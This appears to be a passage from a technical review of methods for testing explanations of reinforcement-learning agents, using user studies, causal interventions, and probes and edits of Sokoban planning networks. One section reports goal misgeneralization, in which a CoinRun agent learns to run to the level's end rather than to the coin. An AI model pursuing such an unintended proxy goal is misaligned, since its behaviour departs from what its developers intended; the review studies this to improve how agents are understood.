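Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a supplement, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone with a strong false belief about an agent may do worse than someone who saw no explanation.

### Predicting goals and actions

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation.

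| Explanation | Correct answers (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The video was the only explanation that showed a stretch of the agent's behaviour, and it did best by far. One goal considerably raised the score for expected rewards. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so participants could recognise its goal from the minus sign. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other goals.

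Guessing one answer too often can also inflate a score. Participants given the sentence about the next action recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, and it was the correct answer in only 100 of the 400. Someone who chose it that often without reading anything would have been right about the surviving agent 36% of the time.

Participants were often very overconfident. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they rated the task or how well they said they understood the explanations. For the sentence about the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose.

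Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied how people use a few examples of an agent's behaviour to predict what it will do in a new situation. One way is to find the most similar example and expect the same action, which corresponds to imitation learning. Another is to infer what the agent is trying to achieve and work out how it would do so, which corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning. Lage and colleagues wrote programs that reconstruct a policy in each of these ways, and selected examples to suit each program. They scored the programs by their accuracy on unseen states and by the difference in value between the original and reconstructed policies. Each program usually did best with the examples selected for it.

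Lage and colleagues then showed the examples to 147 people and asked each to predict an agent's action in nine new situations. The researchers chose situations in which each action was correct about equally often, so nobody could score well by always naming the most common one.

| Task | Examples selected for imitation | Examples selected for inferring the goal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing HIV drugs | 45% (37 people) | 33% (35 people) | 25% |
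| Moving on a grid of coloured tiles | 38% (36 people) | 37% (39 people) | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and the examples selected for imitation gave significantly better results. On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference, but people's reasoning was strongly related to their accuracy. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. This doesn't prove that the approach caused the difference, because people who were good at the task may also have been better at describing what they did.

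On the same questions, programs with matching examples scored 67% to 78% for HIV and 78% to 100% for the grid. The examples therefore contained much more information than most people got from them. A fidelity score computed by a program can greatly overstate what a human reader can predict.

In the storyboard pilot by Takagi and colleagues, nine people matched an animation to one of six runs, which tested recognition rather than prediction. Storyboards did not significantly affect accuracy or ratings of confidence and difficulty, but most participants rated the tool as more useful than just watching animations. Takagi and colleagues call their results preliminary. Even with more participants, the task could not show whether storyboards help people predict an agent's behaviour, because someone could find the right run by comparing pictures, without predicting what the agent would do next.

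### A false explanation that passes

Passing these tests shows that a summary predicts one policy's behaviour under the recorded conditions (the same environment and mix of starting positions), but not that it correctly identifies the cause of that behaviour. In the original corridor, the rule "turn left on the fifth step" passes all of these tests even as a summary of the agent that turns at walls and does not count steps.

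The rule predicts every action and earns the same return, while a policy that picks actions at random would match it in only about 3% of runs. A person who reads the rule can therefore predict every move and has good reason to feel confident.

Some participants in Lage and colleagues' grid study wrote that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had told them that it navigated only by tile colour. If the most rewarding colour happened to be in the centre, this explanation could have predicted the agent's moves perfectly, and only rearranging the tiles would have shown that it was wrong.

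## Testing the summary by changing actions and environments

To separate two possible causes that always occur together, someone has to change one and leave the other alone. They can change the environment, such as by moving an object, or change the agent's chosen action before the environment responds.

### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph. An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

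Suppose a delivery robot uses a pedestrian crossing, where three equations describe what happens:

- light = green or red, with equal probability
- people = walk on green and stand on red with probability 0.9, otherwise the opposite
- robot = go if the light is green, otherwise wait

If the log leaves out the light, it shows the robot going 90% of the time when people walk and 10% of the time when they stand. An analyst might conclude that the robot follows the crowd. To test this, the analyst can ask people to walk regardless of the light, which replaces the second equation with "people = walk". The light is still green half the time, so the robot goes 50% of the time. It also goes 50% of the time if people are told to stand. The crowd therefore has no effect on the robot, despite the difference of 80 percentage points in the log.

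The light is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. If the log had included it, the analyst could have compared occasions with the same light and found that the crowd made no difference. An analyst can therefore sometimes answer a causal question from a log, but only if the log includes every confounder and the suspected cause varies while the confounders stay the same. If everyone always obeyed the light, recording it would not help, because the crowd's behaviour would never vary under the same light. The tester's experiment needs neither condition, because the tester decides what people do.

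In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Déletang and colleagues work through six questions an analyst might ask about an agent and argue that observation alone cannot answer any of them. In one example, agents in a T-shaped maze walk to a reward on the left or right, and the type of floor changes with the reward's position. Because the two change together, watching the agents does not show which one they follow. An analyst can find out by putting the reward on the side that does not match the floor and seeing which way the agents go.

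### Turning a summary into an experiment

The tester first finds a situation in which the summary and a rival explanation predict different actions, and writes both predictions down. For example, the change might be to have people walk on red. "The robot follows the crowd" predicts that it will go, while "the robot obeys the light" predicts that it will wait. The tester then makes that one change, records the agent's actions, and compares them with both predictions and with runs without the change.

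Changing only one thing can be difficult. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally alter other relevant features. Moving a game character, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. A change can also be so unusual that the agent stops behaving sensibly, and then we can learn little from its failure about what it was responding to before.

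### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game where a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Someone watching would probably have written that the agent goes to the coin, and that summary would also have predicted its behaviour in new levels with the coin in the usual place.

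When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will still touch some coins by accident, so the researchers measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent touched the coin somewhat more often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.

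A later test shows why the baseline matters. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result could be mistaken for partial success. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

The summary "The agent runs to the end of the level" also needs testing, because the agent might be heading for the wall at the end or just heading right. Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

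This result contradicted the value function that the agent had learned alongside its policy. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, so an analyst using it to explain the agent's movements would have expected the agent to stop there. Methods that group states by value, such as Topin and Veloso's graphs, can lead to the same kind of error. Adding a coin to the image did not discernibly change the value estimates, so the value function had not learned to value the coin either.

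Two other experiments distinguished between different pairs of explanations. In a maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour mattered more than shape. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

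Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels changed what the CoinRun agent learned and greatly improved its results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. Such variety also helps an analyst, because a log from these levels contains runs in which going to the coin is different from going to the end of the level.

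An agent may fail an altered test because it was pursuing a different goal or because it could not cope with the change. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these by comparing how probable the recorded trajectory is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after starting somewhere new. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on the agent's visible behaviour.

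These experiments used small networks from 2021 and 2022. They establish that the problem occurs, but not how often it occurs in current agents.

### Claims drawn from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues applied similar tests to claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

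Blurring or masking part of an image to make a saliency map can produce an image that never occurs in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of Atari games that let a tester change the game's state and then draw a normal image of the result. They tested three claims about agents from 2019.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, called a tunnel, and people have inferred that the agent aims at it. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the highlighting should move with the bricks when they shifted them sideways. But the highlighting weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right, so it depended on the tunnel's location. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but does not rule out that the agent aims at the tunnel. A direct test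 would move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes in.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, and counting down from 3,000. Every change affected the agent's reward over time, typically because the agent died early. But the highlighting followed almost the same pattern in every condition, and changes in highlighting were at best weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the map could not be used to predict which changes would do the most harm.

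The third claim was that the agent pays more attention to nearby enemies. In a log of 1,000 frames, highlighting and distance were almost unrelated for most of the five enemies, but one enemy was highlighted more strongly when it was closer (correlation −0.28). The researchers then moved enemies nearer or further away and found no significant effect. This experiment could rule out a large effect of distance, but it was too imprecise to rule out one as small as the log suggested. For that one enemy, the estimated slope was −0.011, close to the −0.008 in the log, but the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.035.

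### Shifting the agent's actions

Moving a coin or a tunnel tests a claim that someone already has in mind, but researchers can also use interventions to find an explanation. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does this with a method called *nonlinear targeted causal reduction*. The method looks for a single quantity, computed from the states and actions in an episode, that explains why some episodes earn more reward than others.

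Kekić and colleagues run a trained policy and add a small random shift to each action before the environment receives it. The policy then observes the result and chooses its next action as usual. They repeat each list of shifts in many episodes to separate its effect from other random variation. The shifts have to be large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough to keep the policy's behaviour recognisable. They choose the size at which performance begins to fall sharply.

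The method then fits a small causal model with two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y, connected by a straight-line relationship:

Y = αZ + constant + noise.

Two functions connect this model to the episodes. The first, τ (tau), converts an episode's states and actions into a value of Z, and its rewards into Y. The second, ω (omega), converts a list of shifts into a single shift of Z. In the model, shifts cannot change Y directly, so every effect on reward must be represented through Z.

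The aim is *interventional consistency*, which means that two calculations should agree. One shifts the agent's actions, runs the episodes and summarises them with τ. The other shifts Z in the small model by the amount ω gives. If i is the list of shifts, the condition for exact consistency is

distribution of τ(episodes shifted by i) = distribution of (Y, Z) in the small model shifted by ω(i).

For example, suppose ω gives a shift of 2 for an extra half-unit of torque at one step, and α is 3. The small model predicts that Z will rise by 2 on average and the total reward by 6. If episodes with the extra torque show these changes, and the distributions also have the right spread, the two calculations agree.

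In practice the two distributions agree only approximately, so training minimises a *consistency loss*, the average disagreement over many lists of shifts. Kekić and colleagues measure the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, treating both distributions as normal. For one variable with the same standard deviation s in both distributions, the divergence is the squared difference in means divided by 2s². If the model predicts a rise of 6, the episodes show a rise of 4 and s is 4, the divergence is 4/32, or 0.125. A further penalty keeps Z close to a normal distribution, because a flexible τ could otherwise reduce the loss by giving Z a distribution with several peaks.

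### Making the cause readable

Z would be useless as an explanation if τ were an unreadable neural network. Kekić and colleagues therefore compute it from *Gaussian kernels*, which are bell-shaped curves centred on different values. Each variable at each time step has its own set of curves, 128 for one task and 32 for another. A curve has a high value when the variable is near its centre, and training gives each curve a weight. Z is the sum

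Z = Σ w × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

taken over all variables, time steps and curves, where x is the variable's value, μ is the curve's centre, σ is its width and w is its weight.

The weights for each variable form a heat map of its value against time. The map can show, for instance, that an angle near 1 at step 20 raises Z, while an angle near −1 lowers it. An earlier, linear version of the method gives each variable only one weight per step, so it can show that larger angles are better or worse but not that a middle value is best. The new version still adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of variables, such as torque that helps only when the pendulum is on the left.

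### A pendulum and a table tennis robot

Kekić and colleagues first tested the method on ten artificial models, each with nine possible causes and a known answer. The loss fell almost to zero, and the learned τ and ω came close to the correct ones. The tests used 10 million lists of shifts per model. They also used ordinary neural networks in place of the Gaussian kernels, so they support the training objective but not the readable version of τ.

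The next task was to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The researchers shifted the torque for the first 75 of 200 steps and used the reward from the remaining steps as Y. They ran 100 episodes for each of 100,000 lists of shifts, or 10 million episodes per policy, which is practical only in simulation.

For the first policy, the heat maps separated two groups of episodes. The policy did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise. In their conference slides, Kekić and colleagues give average rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. Rewards in this task are never above zero. The linear version did not reveal this bias, which must come from the policy because the task is symmetrical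 and starting positions were random.

The second policy was unstable at the top. It let the pendulum tip in the positive direction, then pushed it through a full turn to bring it upright again. The ω map showed that more negative torque would improve the reward, particularly towards the end of the shifted period, and recordings of the pendulum's position fit this explanation. The problem also showed up in the linear version. An engineer could test the explanation by adding negative torque near the top and measuring whether the pendulum stays up.

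The third task used a simulated robot arm with eight air-powered muscles, which had to return table tennis balls to a target. The heat maps linked high rewards to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and low rewards to swinging forward too early. They also showed that the robot had more trouble with balls heading for the outside edge of the table or bouncing close to the net. In a plot of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outside than on the inside, which is consistent with the maps.

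The later parts of these maps need to be interpreted more cautiously. An episode ended at about step 90 to 100 if the racket hit the ball and at about step 125 to 135 if it missed, and Kekić and colleagues filled the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. A non-zero reading at step 115 is therefore a sign that the robot has already missed, and τ could use it to predict a low reward even though the reading doesn't cause that outcome. Readings from before the racket meets the ball do not have this problem.

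### Does the uniqueness theorem cover these experiments?

If several very different versions of Z were equally consistent, choosing one as the explanation would be arbitrary. Kekić and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an exactly consistent Z is unique apart from its scale and zero point. Each state and action must equal some function of its causes plus noise, and the noise must have a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Z must also have some effect on Y, and consistency must hold for shifts of every size to every state and action.

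The proof starts with two versions of Z that are both exactly consistent. Because both explain the same changes in reward, the average difference between them must be zero under every possible shift. Shifting the variables slides the noise distribution across this difference, an operation called convolution. A Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product, which must also be zero everywhere. Since the noise's transform is never zero, the difference must be zero.

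The pendulum and table tennis experiments do not meet these conditions, mainly because they shift only actions. Suppose a robot throws a ball, and the distance equals the strength of the throw plus the wind plus some noise, where all three are independent and normally distributed. If the tester shifts only the throw, one consistent model uses Z = throw and treats the wind as noise, and another uses Z = throw + wind. Both predict the effect of every shift in the throw exactly, and neither is a rescaled version of the other. Shifting the wind as well would rule out the first model, because the distance would change while its Z stayed the same.

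The learned models are also only approximately consistent, and the researchers could try only finitely many shifts. They conjecture that if the shifts miss a whole range of values, infinitely many other solutions can make their consistency loss zero. The simulated pendulum also lacks the required noise, because its next position and speed follow exactly from the current ones and the torque. The theorem does fit the artificial models, in which the researchers shifted all nine causes.

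The findings about the two real tasks therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. For the second pendulum policy, the claim that more negative torque would help comes directly from shifting the torque. For the first policy, the starting side is like the wind in that shifting the torque cannot change it. But the simulator chose the side at random, so comparing the two sides is itself an experiment, and it shows that the starting side affects the reward. It does not show that the direction of swing affects the reward, because the direction changed along with the starting side. The maps show which balls the robot handles badly, but shifting the arm's actions adds no evidence about why, because it cannot change the ball's path before it reaches the racket.

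### Causal graphs supplied by a person

Another approach starts with the causal graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal and colleagues introduced *action influence models*. These are structural causal models with actions attached to the arrows, so the equation for a variable depends on which action the agent takes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that this amounts to a separate causal model for each action. With 5 actions and 10 variables, the model needs 50 equations.

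To explain why an agent playing StarCraft II built a barracks instead of a supply depot, the method uses the equations to estimate what each choice would lead to. It then reports the differences along the chain of effects, for example that a barracks leads to more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units. In a study with 120 people, these explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of the agent's actions and their ratings of the explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that the explanations did not significantly increase trust.

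Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the graph beforehand. The method learns the equations but not which variables affect which, so it can't add an arrow that the graph lacks. The graph also describes how actions affect the game, not how the agent chooses them. The agent might build a barracks because its training rewarded that habit at that stage, without using any prediction about soldiers. The explanation would then give the wrong reason for building the barracks, even though it correctly describes what a barracks does.

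### Causal graphs learned from logs

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the graph from recorded trajectories, but experts still choose the variables. For MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, these are mostly counts, such as the number of enemy barracks or friendly workers. For each pair of variables, the method trains a model to predict the change in one from the other and all the remaining variables. It then estimates how the prediction would differ if only the suspected cause had a different value. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of these estimates have the same sign.

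The same comparison worked at the pedestrian crossing once the log included the light, and it has the same weakness here. Zhang and colleagues assume that the variables include every relevant confounder, but unit counts leave out where the units are. If an enemy force near the base leads the agent to build archers and also kills some of its workers, the method might show archers reducing the number of workers. Zhang and colleagues did include the time step, to avoid false arrows between things that merely happen at the same stage of a game.

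One experiment tested whether the arrows leading to an agent's action could predict that action, and compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

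CausalXRL predicted best in three of the four environments. The test covered only cases where the method had found a cause for the action, so these figures do not apply to every step. They also measure prediction, and a method can predict well even if its arrows are not causal. At the crossing, for example, one could predict the robot's action correctly 90% of the time from the crowd alone.

A causal claim needs to be tested by changing the cause, and Zhang and colleagues describe one such test. In one position, the graph implied that producing more heavy units would reduce the number of enemy heavy units. They simulated this, and a new heavy unit did destroy an enemy one. A single success is weak evidence, especially since heavy units are meant to destroy enemy units. Repeating the test from many positions, and predicting the size of each effect in advance, would show how accurate the graph's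 arrows are.

In an exploratory study with eight experienced players, participants answered all eight prediction questions correctly when they had the graph, and four of eight when they instead had earlier states and a list of each feature's contribution. Zhang and colleagues describe the graph as a stand-in for the policy's behaviour over the collected trajectories, and do not claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computation.

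### Giving the agent different goals

A tester can also change the goal if the agent accepts goals as input. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent's choices can reveal a *world model*, the probabilities of what each action will lead to in each state.

Suppose a robot can press a lift button that works with some unknown probability. A tester tells the robot that it will press the button ten times, and asks it to choose a goal beforehand, either that the button works at most k times or that it works more than k times. A capable robot will choose the more likely goal. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, it is acting as if the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses, the range would be much narrower. The tester learns this without pressing the button or looking inside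 the robot.

The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the environment is Markov. The agent must also perform close enough to optimally on a large set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state. The better it performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the recovered model must be. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes the assumption of full observation.

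Most agents that researchers have summarised pursue one fixed goal and do not meet these conditions. The CoinRun agent, for example, cannot be told to go left. The result also concerns only what an observer can extract from the policy's choices. It does not show where a network stores that information or whether the network plans by simulating the future.

### When knowing the causes in the loop is enough

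An agent's observations affect its actions, which in turn affect its later observations. Moving a coin tests how the surroundings affect the agent's actions, while shifting a torque tests how those actions affect what happens next, including how the agent corrects for the shift. Neither test involves examining the network's internals.

That is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a CoinRun agent will collect coins in new places needs only the coin test. An engineer who wants to stop the second pendulum policy from tipping over can add a correction to its torque without knowing which weights cause the mistake. In both cases, the policy must stay the same and be used in conditions similar to those of the test. An agent that ignores a coin in the middle of a level might still respond to one that flashes or moves.

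These tests are not enough to predict what the agent might learn next. A network might detect the coin without using that information, just as the corridor agent keeps a record of odd and even steps but never uses it. Further training could then lead the network to use the information when choosing actions. To find out beforehand whether the network detects the coin, a researcher has to examine its internal computation.

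## Testing the summary against the network's internal computation

Suppose a summary of the counting agent in the corridor reads, "The agent turns left because it has taken four steps." Moving the wall shows that the wall doesn't trigger the turn, but not that the network keeps a count. To test that, a researcher has to find the count inside the network, change it, and see whether the agent turns at a different time.

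### How the test works

The researcher goes through five steps:

1. Name a variable that the agent uses, according to the summary.
2. Write down how the agent's actions should change if the variable had a different value.
3. Find a representation of the variable in the network.
4. Change the representation, let the network carry on, and compare its actions with the written prediction.
5. Make random changes of the same size, to see how often they have the same effect.

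To find a network's representation of a variable, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each internal value by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe predicts the variable accurately on new runs, the network contains that information, although the network may never use it.

The researcher can then edit the representation directly or copy its value from another run. In the second method, called an *interchange intervention*, the researcher copies the part of the source run's internal state that represents the variable over the same part of the base run's state, then lets the base run continue. If the summary is right, the agent will take the action that the summary's rule gives for the base run's observation and the source run's value of the variable. *Interchange intervention accuracy*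 is the share of interventions after which the agent takes that action.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if a fixed mapping links the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, and intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part. Causal abstraction applies the idea behind interventional consistency inside the network.

### Testing the corridor agents

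Suppose the counting agent has 100 memory units, and each step moves their values a distance of 0.5 in one fixed direction. A probe can calculate the number of steps taken by measuring the distance moved along this direction and doubling it. The agent goes left whenever this count is above 3.5.

The count is 1 when the agent chooses its second action and 4 when it chooses its fifth. Copying the count from the fifth step of one run into the second step of another moves the memory a distance of 1.5. If the summary is right, the agent will immediately turn left in the second cell and keep trying to go left, because the count never falls. Copying the count from the second step into the fifth should make the agent push against the end wall three times and turn left on the eighth step.

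A random change of the same size would rarely have these effects. With 100 units, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the counting direction, so the change would typically shift the count by only about 0.3. But most random changes would also barely change anything else the network uses, so this is a weak control. A stronger control is an equally large change to another variable the network represents.

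The accuracy score needs its own baseline. Five steps per run give 25 pairs of base and source steps. If the swap had no effect, the agent's action would still match the prediction in 17 of them, or 68%, because the predicted action is often the one the agent would have taken without the swap. It is better to score only the eight pairs in which the predicted action differs from the original.

Even a perfect score on those pairs can be misleading. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the agent that turns at walls is counting steps, and trains a probe to recognise the fifth step using runs in the original corridor. The agent always meets the wall on that step, so the probe can read the network's wall signal. Copying this signal into the second step makes the agent turn left at once, as the false summary predicts, and only the agent's later actions show that it isn't counting.

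| Change | Agent that counts | Agent that turns at a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-step signal copied into the second step | F L L L …, never gets out | F L F F F L, gets out |
| Second-step signal copied into the fifth step | F F F F F F F L, gets out | F F F F F L, gets out |

The researcher could avoid the mistake by training the probe on corridors of several lengths, where the wall and the step count vary separately. The prediction should also cover several steps after the swap, not just the next action.

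By contrast, the agent that records whether each step is odd or even never uses the record. A probe can read the record perfectly, but swapping it doesn't change what the agent does.

### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Researchers have done much of this testing on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Someone who watched a good agent solve these levels would probably write that it plans ahead.

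The early evidence for planning was behavioural. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. The main version has three layers and updates them three times before every move, in steps called *ticks*. This version solved 99% of new levels drawn from the same source as its training levels.

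Guez and colleagues then made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change while they waited, but the networks kept updating their memory. With the wait, they solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects: coping with new situations, learning from little data and benefiting from extra time. They question whether we should deny that a network is planning if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. But their definition doesn't specify what mechanism produces these effects. Extra time could also help because the network's memory starts empty and takes a few updates to settle, whatever the network stores there.

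### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC with three layers and three ticks per move. They used a stricter definition of planning than Guez and colleagues did, requiring the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

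They guessed that an agent planning on a grid would store its plan square by square, and defined two variables for each square:

- **Agent approach direction.** The direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction.** The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both describe the future, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the run. They collected labels from 3,000 runs and trained linear probes to predict them. For each square, a probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. It had 160 weights, one for each combination of a number and one of the five labels, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself.

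Bush and colleagues scored the probes with macro F1 because most squares have the label "never". Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages over the labels. On new levels, their probes scored far higher than probes that received the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, so the network seems to store information about each square in the matching part of its memory.

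Drawing the predicted directions as arrows on the board produces a map of the plan. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps and mistakes. Over successive ticks, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that left the corridor open.

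These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers chose the examples by hand. A broader test supports the claim that plans improve with time. When the agent had to wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the 15 extra ticks passed. This may also explain the benefit that Guez and colleagues had found.

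Bush and colleagues also saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read both variables well. This fits their account, but many abilities improve together during training, so the timing is weak evidence that the network was using these variables.

### Making the agent follow another plan

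To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited the plan. A probe's weights for a label form a direction in the network's memory. The researchers added these weights to the numbers stored for a square, which pushes the network towards representing that label there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and added the direction of the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of about the same size.

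| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe edits | Agent's route, random edits | Box's route, probe edits | Box's route, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy, because editing the stored plan changed how the agent solved whole levels. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan changed to match the edit.

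The random edits did surprisingly well, though. Each figure is an average over five sets of random directions, and the results varied widely between sets. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. The edits disturbed squares on the short route at every step, and each level offered only one obvious alternative, so almost any disturbance there may sometimes have been enough. A researcher who tried only one set could easily have misjudged the size of the effect.

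### Variables that the network barely uses

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar variables in a DRC that they trained themselves. They used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones, and tried to change single moves. Their edit makes the smallest change to the memory that raises the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level. If *h* is the memory and *p* the probe's weights, the new memory is

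h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where α is the chosen level. For example, if the current score is 5 and α is 30, the edit raises it to exactly 30. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
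| Direction the agent will next leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts a success if the researchers could produce at least one alternative move that didn't lead to an obvious dead end. The probe for the next box predicted more accurately than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on it succeeded less often. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether the network used the information the probe had found.

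Bush and colleagues steered the agent's route more than 90% of the time, but their edits covered many squares and lasted for many steps, in levels with two clear routes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, which may explain their low scores for the agent's direction. They suggest that their edits sometimes failed because the memory of other squares still contained the old plan, so an edit can fail even when the network uses the edited variable.

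The two groups also differ on whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues describe a process like a search from both ends, in which the network evaluates the results. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network holds several complete plans, assigns each a value and picks the best, although they have low confidence in this conclusion. Both could be right if the network improves and corrects a single plan without comparing complete plans.

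### From probes to the network's weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same network, does not use probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that many already have a readable meaning. In a "right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 as *path channels* of this kind.

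They then erased what channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To check whether this difference was due only to the number of channels erased, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. This makes it much more likely that the channels' content mattered, not just their number.

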